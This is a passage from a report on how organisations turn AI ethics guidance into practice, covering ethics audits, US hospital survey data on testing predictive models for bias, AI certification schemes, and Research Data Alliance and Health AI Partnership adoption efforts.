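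The obvious remedy is an ethics-based audit, in which someone examines whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with a set of moral principles, often its own. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is based on 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through such an audit.

The hard parts were ordinary management problems. The company had to decide which systems counted as AI for the audit, get largely independent divisions to work to the same standard, and find a way to measure whether its efforts made any difference. Defining AI is harder than it sounds because a definition broad enough to cover a spreadsheet formula that ranks patients for a clinical trial would bring thousands of such files into the audit, while a narrow one would leave out some that could hurt people.

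Mökander and Floridi studied one large company that had volunteered to be audited, so the case shows that such an audit is feasible and which parts take the most effort, but it can't show that audits make products safer. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) draws on interviews with 34 people involved in such audits in seven countries. It found that the audits copy the stages of a financial audit but tend to lack any measure of success and any report to outsiders. An audit without a public report may still help the company's managers, but nobody else can use it to tell whether the company keeps its principles.

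### Is "gap" the right word?

The discussion so far assumes that a company has a principle and that its staff either follow it or fail to. Do-Ngoc and Carmel disputed this in November 2026. In their view, principles are still unfinished when the work begins, and people discover what a principle requires as they choose data, define categories and decide what a system may infer. These choices look technical even when they are ethical.

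In one example, the developers of a tool that screens workers for signs of forced labour considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided the risk to the workers was too great and left the photographs out. A principle of privacy would not have settled this in advance, because identifying people correctly also protects them.

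Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical concern can get lost. People may not notice it. Somebody may notice it but decide other aims matter more. Somebody may want to act but lack the means, or pass the matter to someone else. The concern may also influence a design that nobody deploys or maintains.

The usual explanation is that staff know what a principle requires but lack the power to act on it. If so, giving them authority, time and rewards should fix most of the problem. But if the principle's meaning is unsettled, people with plenty of power and time will still reach different conclusions about what it requires.

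There is good evidence that the meaning of AI principles is unsettled. In the survey of product managers, 77% said a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like was a challenge, while 37% named a lack of incentives. When ethics workers at technology companies gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. People working against trafficking treated privacy differently. One designed a support chatbot to keep as little information as possible, in case an abuser was watching. Another, who investigated the dark web, said that people who exploit others have no right to privacy and that he would use their data as he saw fit.

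But plenty of evidence also fits the ordinary picture of a gap between principle and practice. Many ethics workers knew what they wanted, such as money to relabel a faulty dataset, and could not get it. Limiting access to model weights to the staff who need it requires little interpretation, but most of the 16 companies showed no sign of having done it. Even in the interviews by Do-Ngoc and Carmel, one developer concluded that he should work alongside the people who would use his tool, but his fellowship gave him neither the money nor the mandate to do so. This gap is also the third of their four points.

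The two pictures therefore apply to different stages of the same job. A missing test might reflect an honest disagreement while the sepsis hospital is still deciding what a fair model means, but once it has written that decision down, a missing test means only that the hospital hasn't run it.

Giving up the word "gap" is also risky. If principles take their meaning from practice, a company can present whatever it already does as its own understanding of fairness. Do-Ngoc and Carmel partly guard against this by asking developers to record which concerns they considered, whose interests they put first, who decided, and on what grounds. Such a record would give critics something specific to object to, though it wouldn't settle who is right. Trafficking survivors might have had views on that, but none were interviewed.

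### The 2026 Accord adds deadlines

The latest voluntary scheme for AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, includes some of the checks that the 2023 commitments lacked. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

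As of 5 December 2026 neither deadline had passed, so there are no effects to report. A date and a named task are at least easier to check than a promise to advance privacy. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and let the public verify them. The deadlines add some precision, but public verification will depend heavily on whether the auditors publish their findings.

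The existence of a safety team will not show much about whether a company acts on its principles. In the 2023 exercise, only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams the resources or authority to deal with risks. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point. The ethics workers at technology companies also had teams. Auditors would learn more by checking whether the new teams can delay a release and whether any of them has done so.

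Five of the six companies also signed the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues have already scored them, from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. Scoring them again in 2027 would show whether they publish more than they did. Only someone with access to the companies' internal records could tell how much of any improvement came from changes in practice rather than in paperwork.

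## Do hospitals check their AI tools as guidance recommends?

Researchers know more about routine practice in American hospitals than in companies because the American Hospital Association (AHA), the industry's trade body, has asked thousands of hospitals the same question. In 2023 and 2024, it asked what share of their predictive models they had tested on their own data. Among hospitals using such models, most said they had tested at least some, and the share that said they had tested all or most of them for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Hospitals that belong to larger groups account for nearly all of that rise, and all the figures are self-reported.

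### Why a model can fail in a new hospital

A predictive model learns from past patients, so it can be wrong about patients who differ from them. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), by the Joint Commission and CHAI, is the guidance American hospitals are now most likely to encounter. It gives the example of a tool built mainly on data from younger, healthy people, which may do worse with older ones. Hospitals also record things differently. For example, if a sepsis model has learned to treat an order for a certain blood test as an early warning sign, that sign is useless in a hospital that orders the test for everyone it admits.

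A model that detects illness equally well everywhere can be much less useful where the illness is rarer. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will develop sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 inpatients develop sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so nearly half the alerts are right. If only 20 in 1,000 develop sepsis, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and nurses will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

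A vendor's test results can't settle these questions, so guidance recommends local evaluation. After testing the model on old records, the hospital can run it in "silent mode", where it scores current patients but nobody on the wards sees the scores, and then compare the scores with what happened to those patients. The hospital has to repeat the check after going live, because its patient population changes and vendors update their models.

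The best-known case of bias shows how long a fault can go unnoticed. Tradeoffs (2025), a health policy podcast, describes a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that a health insurer used to find very sick patients who needed extra support. The algorithm used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients often have less access to care and so cost less, they had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm recommended the same follow-up. The researchers found this only because they happened to get access to the data.

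### Two sets of figures from one survey

Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues published the first national analysis of hospitals' answers to the AHA survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 65% of the 2,425 hospitals in the analysis used predictive models in 2023. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

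In September 2025 the federal office for health technology policy, which pays for the survey, published figures that look far better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Comparing this 74% with Nong's 44% would give the impression that bias testing rose sharply within a year.

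Most of that difference comes from the definition of testing. AHA let hospitals answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, or that they didn't know. The federal headline figures count every answer from "few" upwards, which puts the share of users already testing for bias in 2023 at 73%. If only "all" and "most" count, the 2023 figures fall to 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost exactly what Nong's team reported. Her team therefore seems to have used the stricter definition, which fits its conclusions about hospitals that "systematically evaluated" their models, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

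Two other analyses of the same survey also used the stricter definition: *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025).

| Analysis | Survey year | Some models or more: accuracy | Some models or more: bias | All or most models: accuracy | All or most models: bias |
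|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | – | – | 61% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | – | – | 63% | 45% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | 80% | 73% | 63% | 44% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | 82% | 74% | 71% | 57% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | – | – | 71% | 57% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | – | – | 66% | 53% |

The columns headed "some models or more" also include hospitals that answered "few". The 2024 figures from Everson and colleagues are probably lower because they also cover hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts. Those hospitals may be less organised about testing. The rows in the table agree closely, but they all come from one questionnaire, and Jordan Everson, a federal official, co-wrote three of the four analyses, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

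All the percentages in the table are shares of the hospitals that use predictive models, so they must be multiplied by the share of hospitals using such models to get national figures. In 2023, about 36% of US hospitals (65% × 56%) were using predictive models without having tested most of them for bias. In 2024, about 31% were.

Bias testing did change between the two years, but more narrowly than the headlines suggest. The share of hospitals testing at least a few models for bias hardly moved, while the share testing most or all of them rose by 13 percentage points. It seems that hospitals already doing some testing extended it to more models, and that few started from nothing. Part of the rise could also reflect differences in which hospitals answered each year. Huang and colleagues had 4,055 yearly responses from 2,562 hospitals, so about 1,500 hospitals answered in both years, and tracking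 only those would give a clearer measure of the change.

### Who does the checking

The federal brief breaks the answers down by type of hospital. These are the shares of users that had tested all or most of their models for bias:

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| Uses the leading EHR vendor | 45% | 64% |
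| Uses another vendor | 42% | 45% |
| 400 beds or more | 45% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 41% | 52% |
| Urban | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 37% | 50% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |

System membership matters most. The gap between system members and independent hospitals almost doubled in a year, from 16 to 31 percentage points, because the rate rose among system members and barely changed among independent hospitals. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive models, so their 31% could be off by about seven points either way, which is far less than the gap.

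Large and small hospitals differed more in whether they used predictive AI than in whether they tested it for bias. In 2024, 96% of large hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 59% of small ones, but among hospitals that used it, the difference in bias testing was nine percentage points. Rural hospitals improved about as much as urban ones.

Nong's team looked at two characteristics that the federal table leaves out. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* (2025), hospitals with high operating margins reported more local testing, and so did those that had built their own models. The team explains the second result by saying that people who can build a model can also test one. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were also more likely to test than those that used them for billing or for following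 up outpatients.

### Money, vendors or advice?

Resources are the obvious explanation for the pattern, because testing is expensive. Huang and colleagues favour this explanation, though they note that they did not measure resources directly. Size, location and system membership are stand-ins for money and skilled staff. In the payoff model used earlier, these hospitals differ mainly in C, the cost of changing the work. A system with 20 hospitals can test a model once and share the result, while an independent hospital must pay for the whole test.

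Small hospitals see too few patients to check an AI tool with their own data alone, so they need data from other hospitals as much as they need an analyst. A critical access hospital, the federal category for small, remote hospitals, has fewer than 25 beds. If it sees 20 sepsis cases a year, five of them in Black patients, it would need ten years to collect 50 cases in Black patients. The vendor would have replaced the model long before then, and 50 cases would still leave a margin of error of about 15 points, as in the earlier example.

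Yet 47% of critical access hospitals that used predictive AI said they had tested all or most of it for bias. Few of them can have run a meaningful test on their own patients. The likely explanation is the wording of AHA's question, which asked about evaluation "using data from your hospital or health system". A rural hospital in a large system can truthfully answer "all" if the system tested the models on pooled records, even if nearly all of those records came from city patients. System members' apparent advantage may therefore come partly from the question's wording. Pooled testing is still useful, but it can miss a model's failures on a particular hospital's patients, which local evaluation is meant to catch.

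Resources also explain the rise in testing between 2023 and 2024 poorly, because hospitals did not become much richer in a year. The EHR vendor may be a better explanation. The share of hospitals testing most models for bias rose by 19 points among customers of Epic, the leading EHR vendor, and by three points among other hospitals. The two groups had been almost level in 2023. Something Epic changed could have produced this pattern, such as a new accuracy page or better documentation. This is a guess, because Epic's customers differ from other hospitals in many ways and AHA did not ask why hospitals had started testing more. If it is right, it matters a great deal, because 80% of hospitals using models in 2024 had models from their EHR vendor, and a change by one company would reach more hospitals than webinars would.

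Law may also prompt hospitals to check their AI tools. Under the Biden administration, the federal health department finalised a rule requiring vendors of certified health software to give customers information that helps them evaluate AI tools. Nong told Tradeoffs that hospitals need to know how a tool was designed and whether its designers used patients like the hospitals' own, and she expected the rule to encourage testing.

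Guidance therefore has no clear effect of its own. NIST's AI framework came out two months before the first survey began, and other bodies published advice on health AI in the same period, so guidance may well have contributed. But AHA did not ask hospitals which guidance, if any, they had read or followed. Chang and colleagues call for research on how different frameworks contribute to evaluation.

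The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip testing: cost, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm and a belief that nobody requires it. Clear guidance could correct the underestimate of harm, but it can't do much about cost or capacity, and hospitals are mostly correct that nobody requires testing.

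Nong described poorly resourced hospitals as having "two bad choices": use tools they can't check, or go without tools that might help their patients. Her preferred remedy is regional centres that could help hospitals evaluate AI tools, similar to those the US government funded to help hospitals adopt electronic records. Networks such as the Health AI Partnership already offer some hospitals this kind of support.

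### What "evaluated" can mean

The AHA asked chief executives to pass the questionnaire to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. That person may want the hospital to look careful and may not know what the data team does. Huang and colleagues list both problems as limitations of their study.

Many hospitals appear not to know how much testing their models have had. In 2024, 21% of hospitals using models didn't know what share had been tested for bias, and 15% didn't know what share had been tested for accuracy. The brief's notes imply that these hospitals remain in the denominator. If so, only about 5% said they had tested none of their models for bias, and the true share that had tested at least a few could be anywhere from 74% to 95%. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their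 models rose from 1% in 2023 to 17% in 2024. These hospitals are unlikely to have tested their models carefully.

Nonresponse is a smaller concern. Of the non-federal acute care hospitals AHA approached, 58% replied in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Nonrespondents were more often small, rural and independent, which are the groups that test least. All the analyses gave extra weight to respondents that resembled the nonrespondents, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as whether a hospital had staff with time to complete the survey.

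Among hospitals using predictive AI in the AHA's 2024 survey, assigned responsibility for evaluating models was far more common than routine testing. Only 3% said nobody was accountable for evaluation, while 57% reported routine testing for bias. Two-thirds had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI, and 74% named more than one accountable party. Naming several parties could mean careful oversight, or it could mean that each assumes another has done the test, as some product managers in the company interviews did.

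The survey also doesn't record how a hospital "evaluated" a model. A full comparison of error rates between groups counts, and a glance at a vendor's chart might too. Before working on the survey, Nong interviewed people at 13 academic medical centres, which are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. Their processes ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool to a single person who decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described any consideration of equity. The interviews took place before November 2023, and 13 centres can't represent the country, but if leading hospitals worked this way, a smaller hospital's report that it evaluated its models deserves some scepticism.

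The answers still carry some information. Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that were already using generative AI, the kind that writes text, within their EHR or planned to within a year. Those that did all three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) on most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did only one. Answers given purely for public relations would probably not go together with caution elsewhere. The same study found that hospitals tended to do everything or nothing, with 47% doing all three checks on most models and 33% doing none. That looks more like the result of having or lacking a working process than of separate decisions about each check.

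A hospital can also pass every test AHA asked about and still harm patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a scheduling tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments, using characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. The software then double-booked those patients' slots. If both patients turned up, each got less time with the clinician. Even perfectly accurate predictions would have had the same effect. Clinicians there decided against double-booking and instead offered likely no-shows flexible times, video visits, and help with transport or childcare. They found the problem by asking how the hospital would use the predictions, which error rates don't measure.

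### Generative AI has outrun the figures

The latest published evaluation figures date from the summer of 2024, and hospitals' use of AI has changed a lot since. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed AHA's 2025 survey, which 55% of non-federal acute care hospitals answered. They found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. A year earlier, about 32% had generative AI within their EHR and another 25% planned to add it, so hospitals adopted it much faster than they had expected. The paper covers adoption and where the tools came from, but not whether hospitals tested them.

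The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. These notes have to be checked differently from a sepsis score. A sepsis prediction turns out right or wrong within days, but someone has to compare a note with the conversation to notice a missing symptom. Everson and colleagues say the science of ensuring that such tools are fair and safe is still emerging. A hospital that tests all its predictive models as guidance recommends may therefore have no method for checking the AI it uses most.

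Hospitals that used any AI reported an average of about nine of the 16 uses on AHA's list, which multiplies the work of checking them. Richwine and colleagues found that system members and Epic customers were again the most likely to adopt. The gap between critical access hospitals and others was statistically significant for predictive AI but not for generative AI, so the tools seem to be reaching small hospitals faster than the capacity to test them. All of these surveys cover only the United States, where private systems and one dominant vendor shape the results, so they are a poor guide to hospitals elsewhere.

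### From advice to a certificate

One route from voluntary guidance to an inspector asking for test data is unusually well documented. Joint Commission is the main body that accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. They announced a partnership in June 2025 and published guidance together that September. To prepare it, Joint Commission reviewed existing frameworks, including NIST's, and surveyed the hospitals it accredits.

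The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Under the guidance, a hospital using the sepsis model should ask the vendor how it tested for bias and in which populations, make sure someone has tuned or tested the model on local data, and keep checking the model after launch. The hospital may do this itself or with the vendor's help, and may use existing committees. This keeps C low, but a vendor that helps check its own product has an interest in the result.

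Much of the guidance is loosely worded. For example, hospitals should have a process to identify and address bias "when possible". Small hospitals could hardly accept stricter wording, but the looser wording also excuses the independent hospitals where the survey found the least testing, since they can fairly say they can't test properly.

The guidance and Nong also disagree about which tools hospitals should monitor most closely. Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to scale monitoring to risk, starting with how close a tool is to decisions about patient care, and say they can check administrative tools just "periodically". Nong thinks clinical tools already have regulators, lawyers and quality teams watching them. She worries more about billing and scheduling, where a biased model could send some patients to debt collectors sooner, and her team called the idea that administrative AI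 is lower risk a possible "misperception". She has a good case, because billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI, rising from 36% of users in 2023 to 61% in 2024. The guidance does cover administrative tools and mentions bias that limits access to care, so a hospital could follow it and still give billing high priority, but starting with closeness to patient care favors clinical tools.

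In June 2026 CHAI published playbooks to turn the guidance into working procedures, and a week later Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* (2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations contributed to the playbooks, which cover eight topics, from AI policy to managing outside vendors. One topic is organisational resources, which most of the frameworks that Alami's team graded handled badly.

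Certification covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. It applies to the organisation, not to any AI product. Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a health care law firm, adds that certification does not determine whether a particular use of AI is appropriate. Certification also does not measure whether patients do better, so it reaches routine practice at most on the six-stage scale.

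Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first organisation to earn Joint Commission's AI certification, in July 2026. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). Joint Commission used the tracer method from its ordinary hospital inspections. The reviewer picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked to see "literally everything associated with it", including the vendor contract, the data used to evaluate the tool and its risk assessment. The reviewer then asked the staff who were supposed to use the tool whether they did. One emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

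This is Klein's account of an inspection his network passed, but the method is much better than a questionnaire because a hospital with a policy and no test reports would have nothing to show. A tracer still covers only a sample of tools. If a hospital had tested 30 of its 40 tools, a reviewer would find nothing wrong 75% of the time after picking one at random, and about 41% of the time after picking three. Tools missing from the inventory can't be picked at all.

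Uptake of the certificate is hard to judge so soon. Joint Commission planned to offer it to its more than 22,000 accredited and certified organisations (HIT Consultant, 2025), but the version it launched is for hospitals and health systems, which are far fewer. Joint Commission's leaders said they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The first holder was a large system that had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*), so the certificate recognised good practice there and probably did little to create it. The hospitals least likely to apply are those that lose nothing by staying uncertified and can't afford to qualify.

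*ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that the American College of Radiology will try out another such scheme, an AI accreditation programme for radiology facilities, at ten pilot sites in 2027. Researchers could test whether any of these schemes changes practice, because AHA's answers from 2023 and 2024 provide a baseline, which nobody had for the White House commitments. They would need to follow hospitals that become certified and similar ones that don't, and check whether testing rises faster in the first group after certification than it did before.

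## Do research alliances and mentoring networks help institutions apply guidance?

Certificates reward hospitals that can already test their AI tools, but clinics without an analyst need someone to teach them how. Research alliances and mentoring networks both try to provide that help. An alliance involves future users in writing guidance and then looks for institutions willing to try it. A mentoring network connects experienced institutions with beginners. Some organisations have made changes after taking part in these programmes, but no published measurements show how much of the change the programmes caused. Trials of similar help for doctors and nurses suggest that it usually has a real but small effect.

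### From proposal to recommendation

By 2025 the Research Data Alliance (RDA) had more than 15,500 members and had produced over 150 recommendations and other outputs, according to its white paper *The Value of RDA for Policy* (2025). Volunteers in working groups write these outputs. A new group first submits a case statement explaining what it will produce and why people would use it. According to the *RDA WG Case Statement Template*, members comment on the proposal, a Technical Advisory Board reviews it on technical grounds, and the Council reviews it on strategic grounds.

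The group on AI and data visitation was chosen in a competitive call for projects on the European Open Science Cloud, the EU's effort to connect research data services. Its *Case Statement* (2022) planned about 18 months of monthly video meetings and five products: a survey of existing frameworks, a guide to the law, guidance on informed consent, guidance for ethics committees and an AI bill of rights. The group also assigned junior researchers to each team as mentees, eight in the end. The mentees learned to write guidance, which is different from helping an institution apply it.

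*AI Bill of Rights Recommendation* (Ezigbo, Martis and colleagues, 2024) lists eight things that any company, university or hospital should have: a policy on acceptable uses, an oversight committee, staff training, impact assessment, monitoring, disclosure, checks on vendors and tests for bias. Despite the paper's title, most of these are management tasks. The entry on bias names three types (systemic, human and computational) and recommends action at every stage of a system's life, but an analyst at the sepsis hospital would still have to work out which test to run. The entries on vendors and disclosure are headings with no further detail.

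The group's *Guidance for Informed Consent in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* covers the conditions for free choice and other ways to involve people where ordinary consent doesn't work. *Bridging AI international policy and practice*, a conference presentation on the group's work (Crawley, Meyers and colleagues, 2025), argues that a single signature is not enough for AI research and favours "dynamic consent", which lets participants change their minds as the uses of their data change. The third text helps ethics committees decide what to ask when a research proposal involves AI or data visitation.

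Members have a month to consider whether a finished draft advances the Alliance's mission and fits its principles. Meanwhile, staff question the two adopters, whom the group's chairs have nominated. The Council endorses the draft if it finds consensus. This process is more demanding than the one most AI guidance goes through, since at least two organisations must have tried the text. But none of these steps tests whether following the recommendation improves anything, and the chairs are unlikely to nominate an organisation that tried it and gave up.

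### The FAIRlyz case

The best-documented adoption of the group's guidance involves FAIRlyz, a data-quality platform made by the American company Lifetime Omics. Biomedical datasets often contain errors, which researchers may discover only after spending months getting permission to use the data. FAIRlyz runs its checks inside the data owner's own computing environment and puts the results in a central registry, so other researchers can judge a dataset without receiving a copy.

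Lifetime Omics demonstrated the platform, which was still in its pilot stage, at the working group's December 2024 webinar on data visitation (2024). Francis Crawley, a co-chair of the group, applied for a grant to bring the guidance and the platform together. In the *RDA TIGER Cascade Grant Application Form*, Crawley (2025) requested €40,000. Lifetime Omics would get €27,000 for its work and the use of its technology, and the rest would pay for travel, publication and project management. The project was one of seven that the programme funded over two rounds.

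The Alliance described what followed in *Strengthening Secure and Ethical Data Visitation in FAIRlyz*. The team first did a full security evaluation of the platform against the working group's recommendations and NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information on other organisations' computers. They used the findings to decide which parts to redesign first. Developers at Lifetime Omics then made the changes, with weekly feedback from the project's participants. They strengthened authentication, which is how users prove who they are, and added support for more types of data.

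They also added a consent check for each person in a dataset. Suppose 40 of a study's 500 participants agreed only to diabetes research. A check on the whole study might clear all 500 records for a cancer project, but a check on each person would catch those 40. Crawley and colleagues wrote that the design followed dbGaP, the US National Institutes of Health's database of genetic studies, and used a standard vocabulary for types of consent.

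Volunteers in several time zones tested the new version, and the team prepared datasets from ImmPort, a public immunology data repository. The project also published sample wording on data visitation for research protocols and consent forms, and a template for assessing a platform's security. The suggested wording includes a promise to participants that only summaries without names will leave the place where their data are stored.

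The account reports that data librarians took an active part and improved the tool considerably, but few biomedical researchers did, although they would have to change their daily routine. The librarians' enthusiasm makes sense because looking after data is their job, whereas researchers would put in hours of work now for a cleaner dataset later. Some users also had computers too weak to run the software, and differences between operating systems caused trouble.

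### How much the case proves

The case shows that a software team can turn some of the guidance into working features in under a year. This is useful because a principle about consent could easily have proved too vague to program. The case is much weaker evidence that the guidance spreads, because the people involved were so closely connected.

The same few people wrote some of the guidance, applied for the grant, made the changes and reported on the result. Patricia Buendia founded and runs Lifetime Omics. The record of the October 2025 conference session describes her as a member of the working group, and the group's page now lists her as a chair. Crawley applied for the grant. Natalie Meyers, another co-chair, helped write the AI bill of rights and then presented the adoption project at the conference. Buendia is an author of every publication listed for the project on the *RDA TIGER Cascade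 Grant Projects* page, several with the group's chairs.

The FAIRlyz case doesn't show whether an adopter with no ties to the working group would have found the guidance, thought it worth the trouble and paid for the work. The account is also a success story on the Alliance's own website, written with the programme's support. None of this is improper, since the grants existed to encourage adoption, the applicants disclosed the budget, and a working group would naturally turn to a member who had suitable software.

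It is also hard to tell which document caused which change. NIST 800-171 has a family of authentication requirements, so the stronger logins may have come more from that standard than from the Alliance. The consent checks match the Alliance's guidance much better, although their design came from dbGaP. For both changes, the team had an older, more specific model to copy, which probably made the work easier.

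FAIRlyz reached the assigned responsibility stage of the six-stage scale because a named team had money and deadlines. The account describes testing but doesn't establish that researchers now use the consent checks in ordinary work. It also gives no count of testers, datasets, or records that the checks stopped. Crawley and colleagues described plans to replace external AI services with a model that runs locally, so that data would stay isolated. This suggests that in October 2025 the platform still depended partly on outside services, even though its purpose is to keep data in place.

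Further adopters are hard to find. Speakers at the October 2025 session invited institutions to use the consent and protocol wording but named none that had. The developers of FAIRlyz were still looking for data owners to confirm that it met real needs. This is only weak evidence that nobody else has adopted the guidance, because a university that pastes a paragraph into its consent form has no reason to tell the Alliance.

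### How other Alliance recommendations spread

The Alliance has a longer record outside AI. Its *Outputs Card Deck* (2022) lists 38 flagship recommendations and outputs, along with more than 100 cases of adoption. The Alliance defines adoption broadly, counting direct use, adaptation to a particular setting, and "influence", which includes inspiring further work. An organisation could therefore count as an adopter after borrowing an idea without changing its routine practice.

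Funding has often helped institutions apply guidance. An earlier European programme distributed €751,000 in grants, some for adoption projects, as Bangert and Fava report in *Cascading Grants Management*. More than half of its 87 awards to outsiders paid for travel. Another part of that programme increased the number of published adoption stories, according to RDA Europe's *Final RDA Results, Adoption & Take-Up Report* (2020). A rise in published stories may therefore reflect more effort to collect them.

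In *Evaluation of the adoption of the RDA recommendations*, Barbosa, Castro and Ribeiro (2020) used questionnaires to ask potential users at the University of Porto whether particular recommendations were useful, interesting and possible to adopt. The answers can show which recommendations have a chance of being adopted, but not what anyone did afterwards.

The Alliance's framework for journals' data policies has probably spread most widely. It came out in June 2020 and sorts 14 policy features into six levels of strictness. From the third level up, authors must include a statement saying where their data are. The Alliance names the publishers PLOS and Springer Nature among the adopters and credits the framework with a measurable rise in journal data policies. However, the working group built the six levels by reviewing the existing policies of publishers that together had more than 10,000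 journals. A publisher's policy may therefore match the framework either because the publisher followed it or because the working group drew on that policy.

Slovenia is more instructive because the first attempt there stalled. A national group translated the framework and ran a pilot with editors from several disciplines, and a handful of journals wrote policies based on it. The Alliance's white paper attributes the stall to editors' lack of time, a lack of technical support and the absence of any monitoring. The text seems to have been good enough. In 2025 the group started again with the national research funder, working groups and pilot journals that have their own data editors. This is one country's experience as the adopters describe it, but they had no obvious motive to invent a failure, and the causes they name also keep hospitals from testing their models.

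### What a mentor can pass on

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation plays a leading part in the Health AI Partnership. *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net* (Balu and Hasan, 2025) puts the wider network at more than 22 organisations. The Partnership drew on interviews with 89 professionals to divide the use of an AI tool into eight decisions. They begin with choosing a problem and working out what an AI product would have to do, and end with updating the tool or switching it off. The fifth is local evaluation, in which staff check the tool for safety, effectiveness and fairness where they intend to use it, before it affects any patient.

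An example from Duke shows why experience matters in applying guidance. A team there built a model to predict sepsis in children, and it did well on old records and then on records from a later period. At a setting that caught half of the sepsis cases, about 61% of its alerts were right. The team then ran the model silently on 1,475 current hospital visits over two months. They expected two alarms a day and got 30, because the model raised an alarm for almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

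The cause was label leakage, meaning the training data contained clues to the answer that would not be available in real use. When the team retrained the model without one processing step, its score for picking out the rare true cases fell from 0.483 to 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so nearly all of its apparent skill had come from the leak. A hospital that followed the usual advice to test on its own past records would have approved this model. Someone who has been misled this way can warn others to run the silent trial and count the alarms.

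The same project's team had to run 389 checks on whether the data were complete, correctly formatted and plausible before relying on them. Two other projects needed 877 and 1,034 checks. Balu and Hasan acknowledge that the Partnership's procedure for finding bias takes expertise, technology and staff time, even though the documents are free. A mentor can reduce these demands, but someone at the clinic still has to do the checks.

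### Five organisations in the Practice Network

The Partnership's Practice Network offers this help to institutions with little money. It began in 2024 with philanthropic funding and a first cohort of five. *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI* (Stewart, 2025) lists them as San Ysidro Health, North Country HealthCare, the Health Center of Southeast Texas, the Community-University Health Care Center in Minneapolis and WakeMed, a hospital organisation in North Carolina. The first four are federally qualified health centres, clinics that the US government supports to treat people whether or not they can pay.

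Each of the five members chose one tool to work on. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* lists one medical device, two programs that draft clinical notes, and two products from suppliers of electronic records. Experienced institutions act as hubs and the five members as spokes. The members attend monthly sessions on good practice, a separate series for clinics like theirs, and office hours where they can ask about their own cases.

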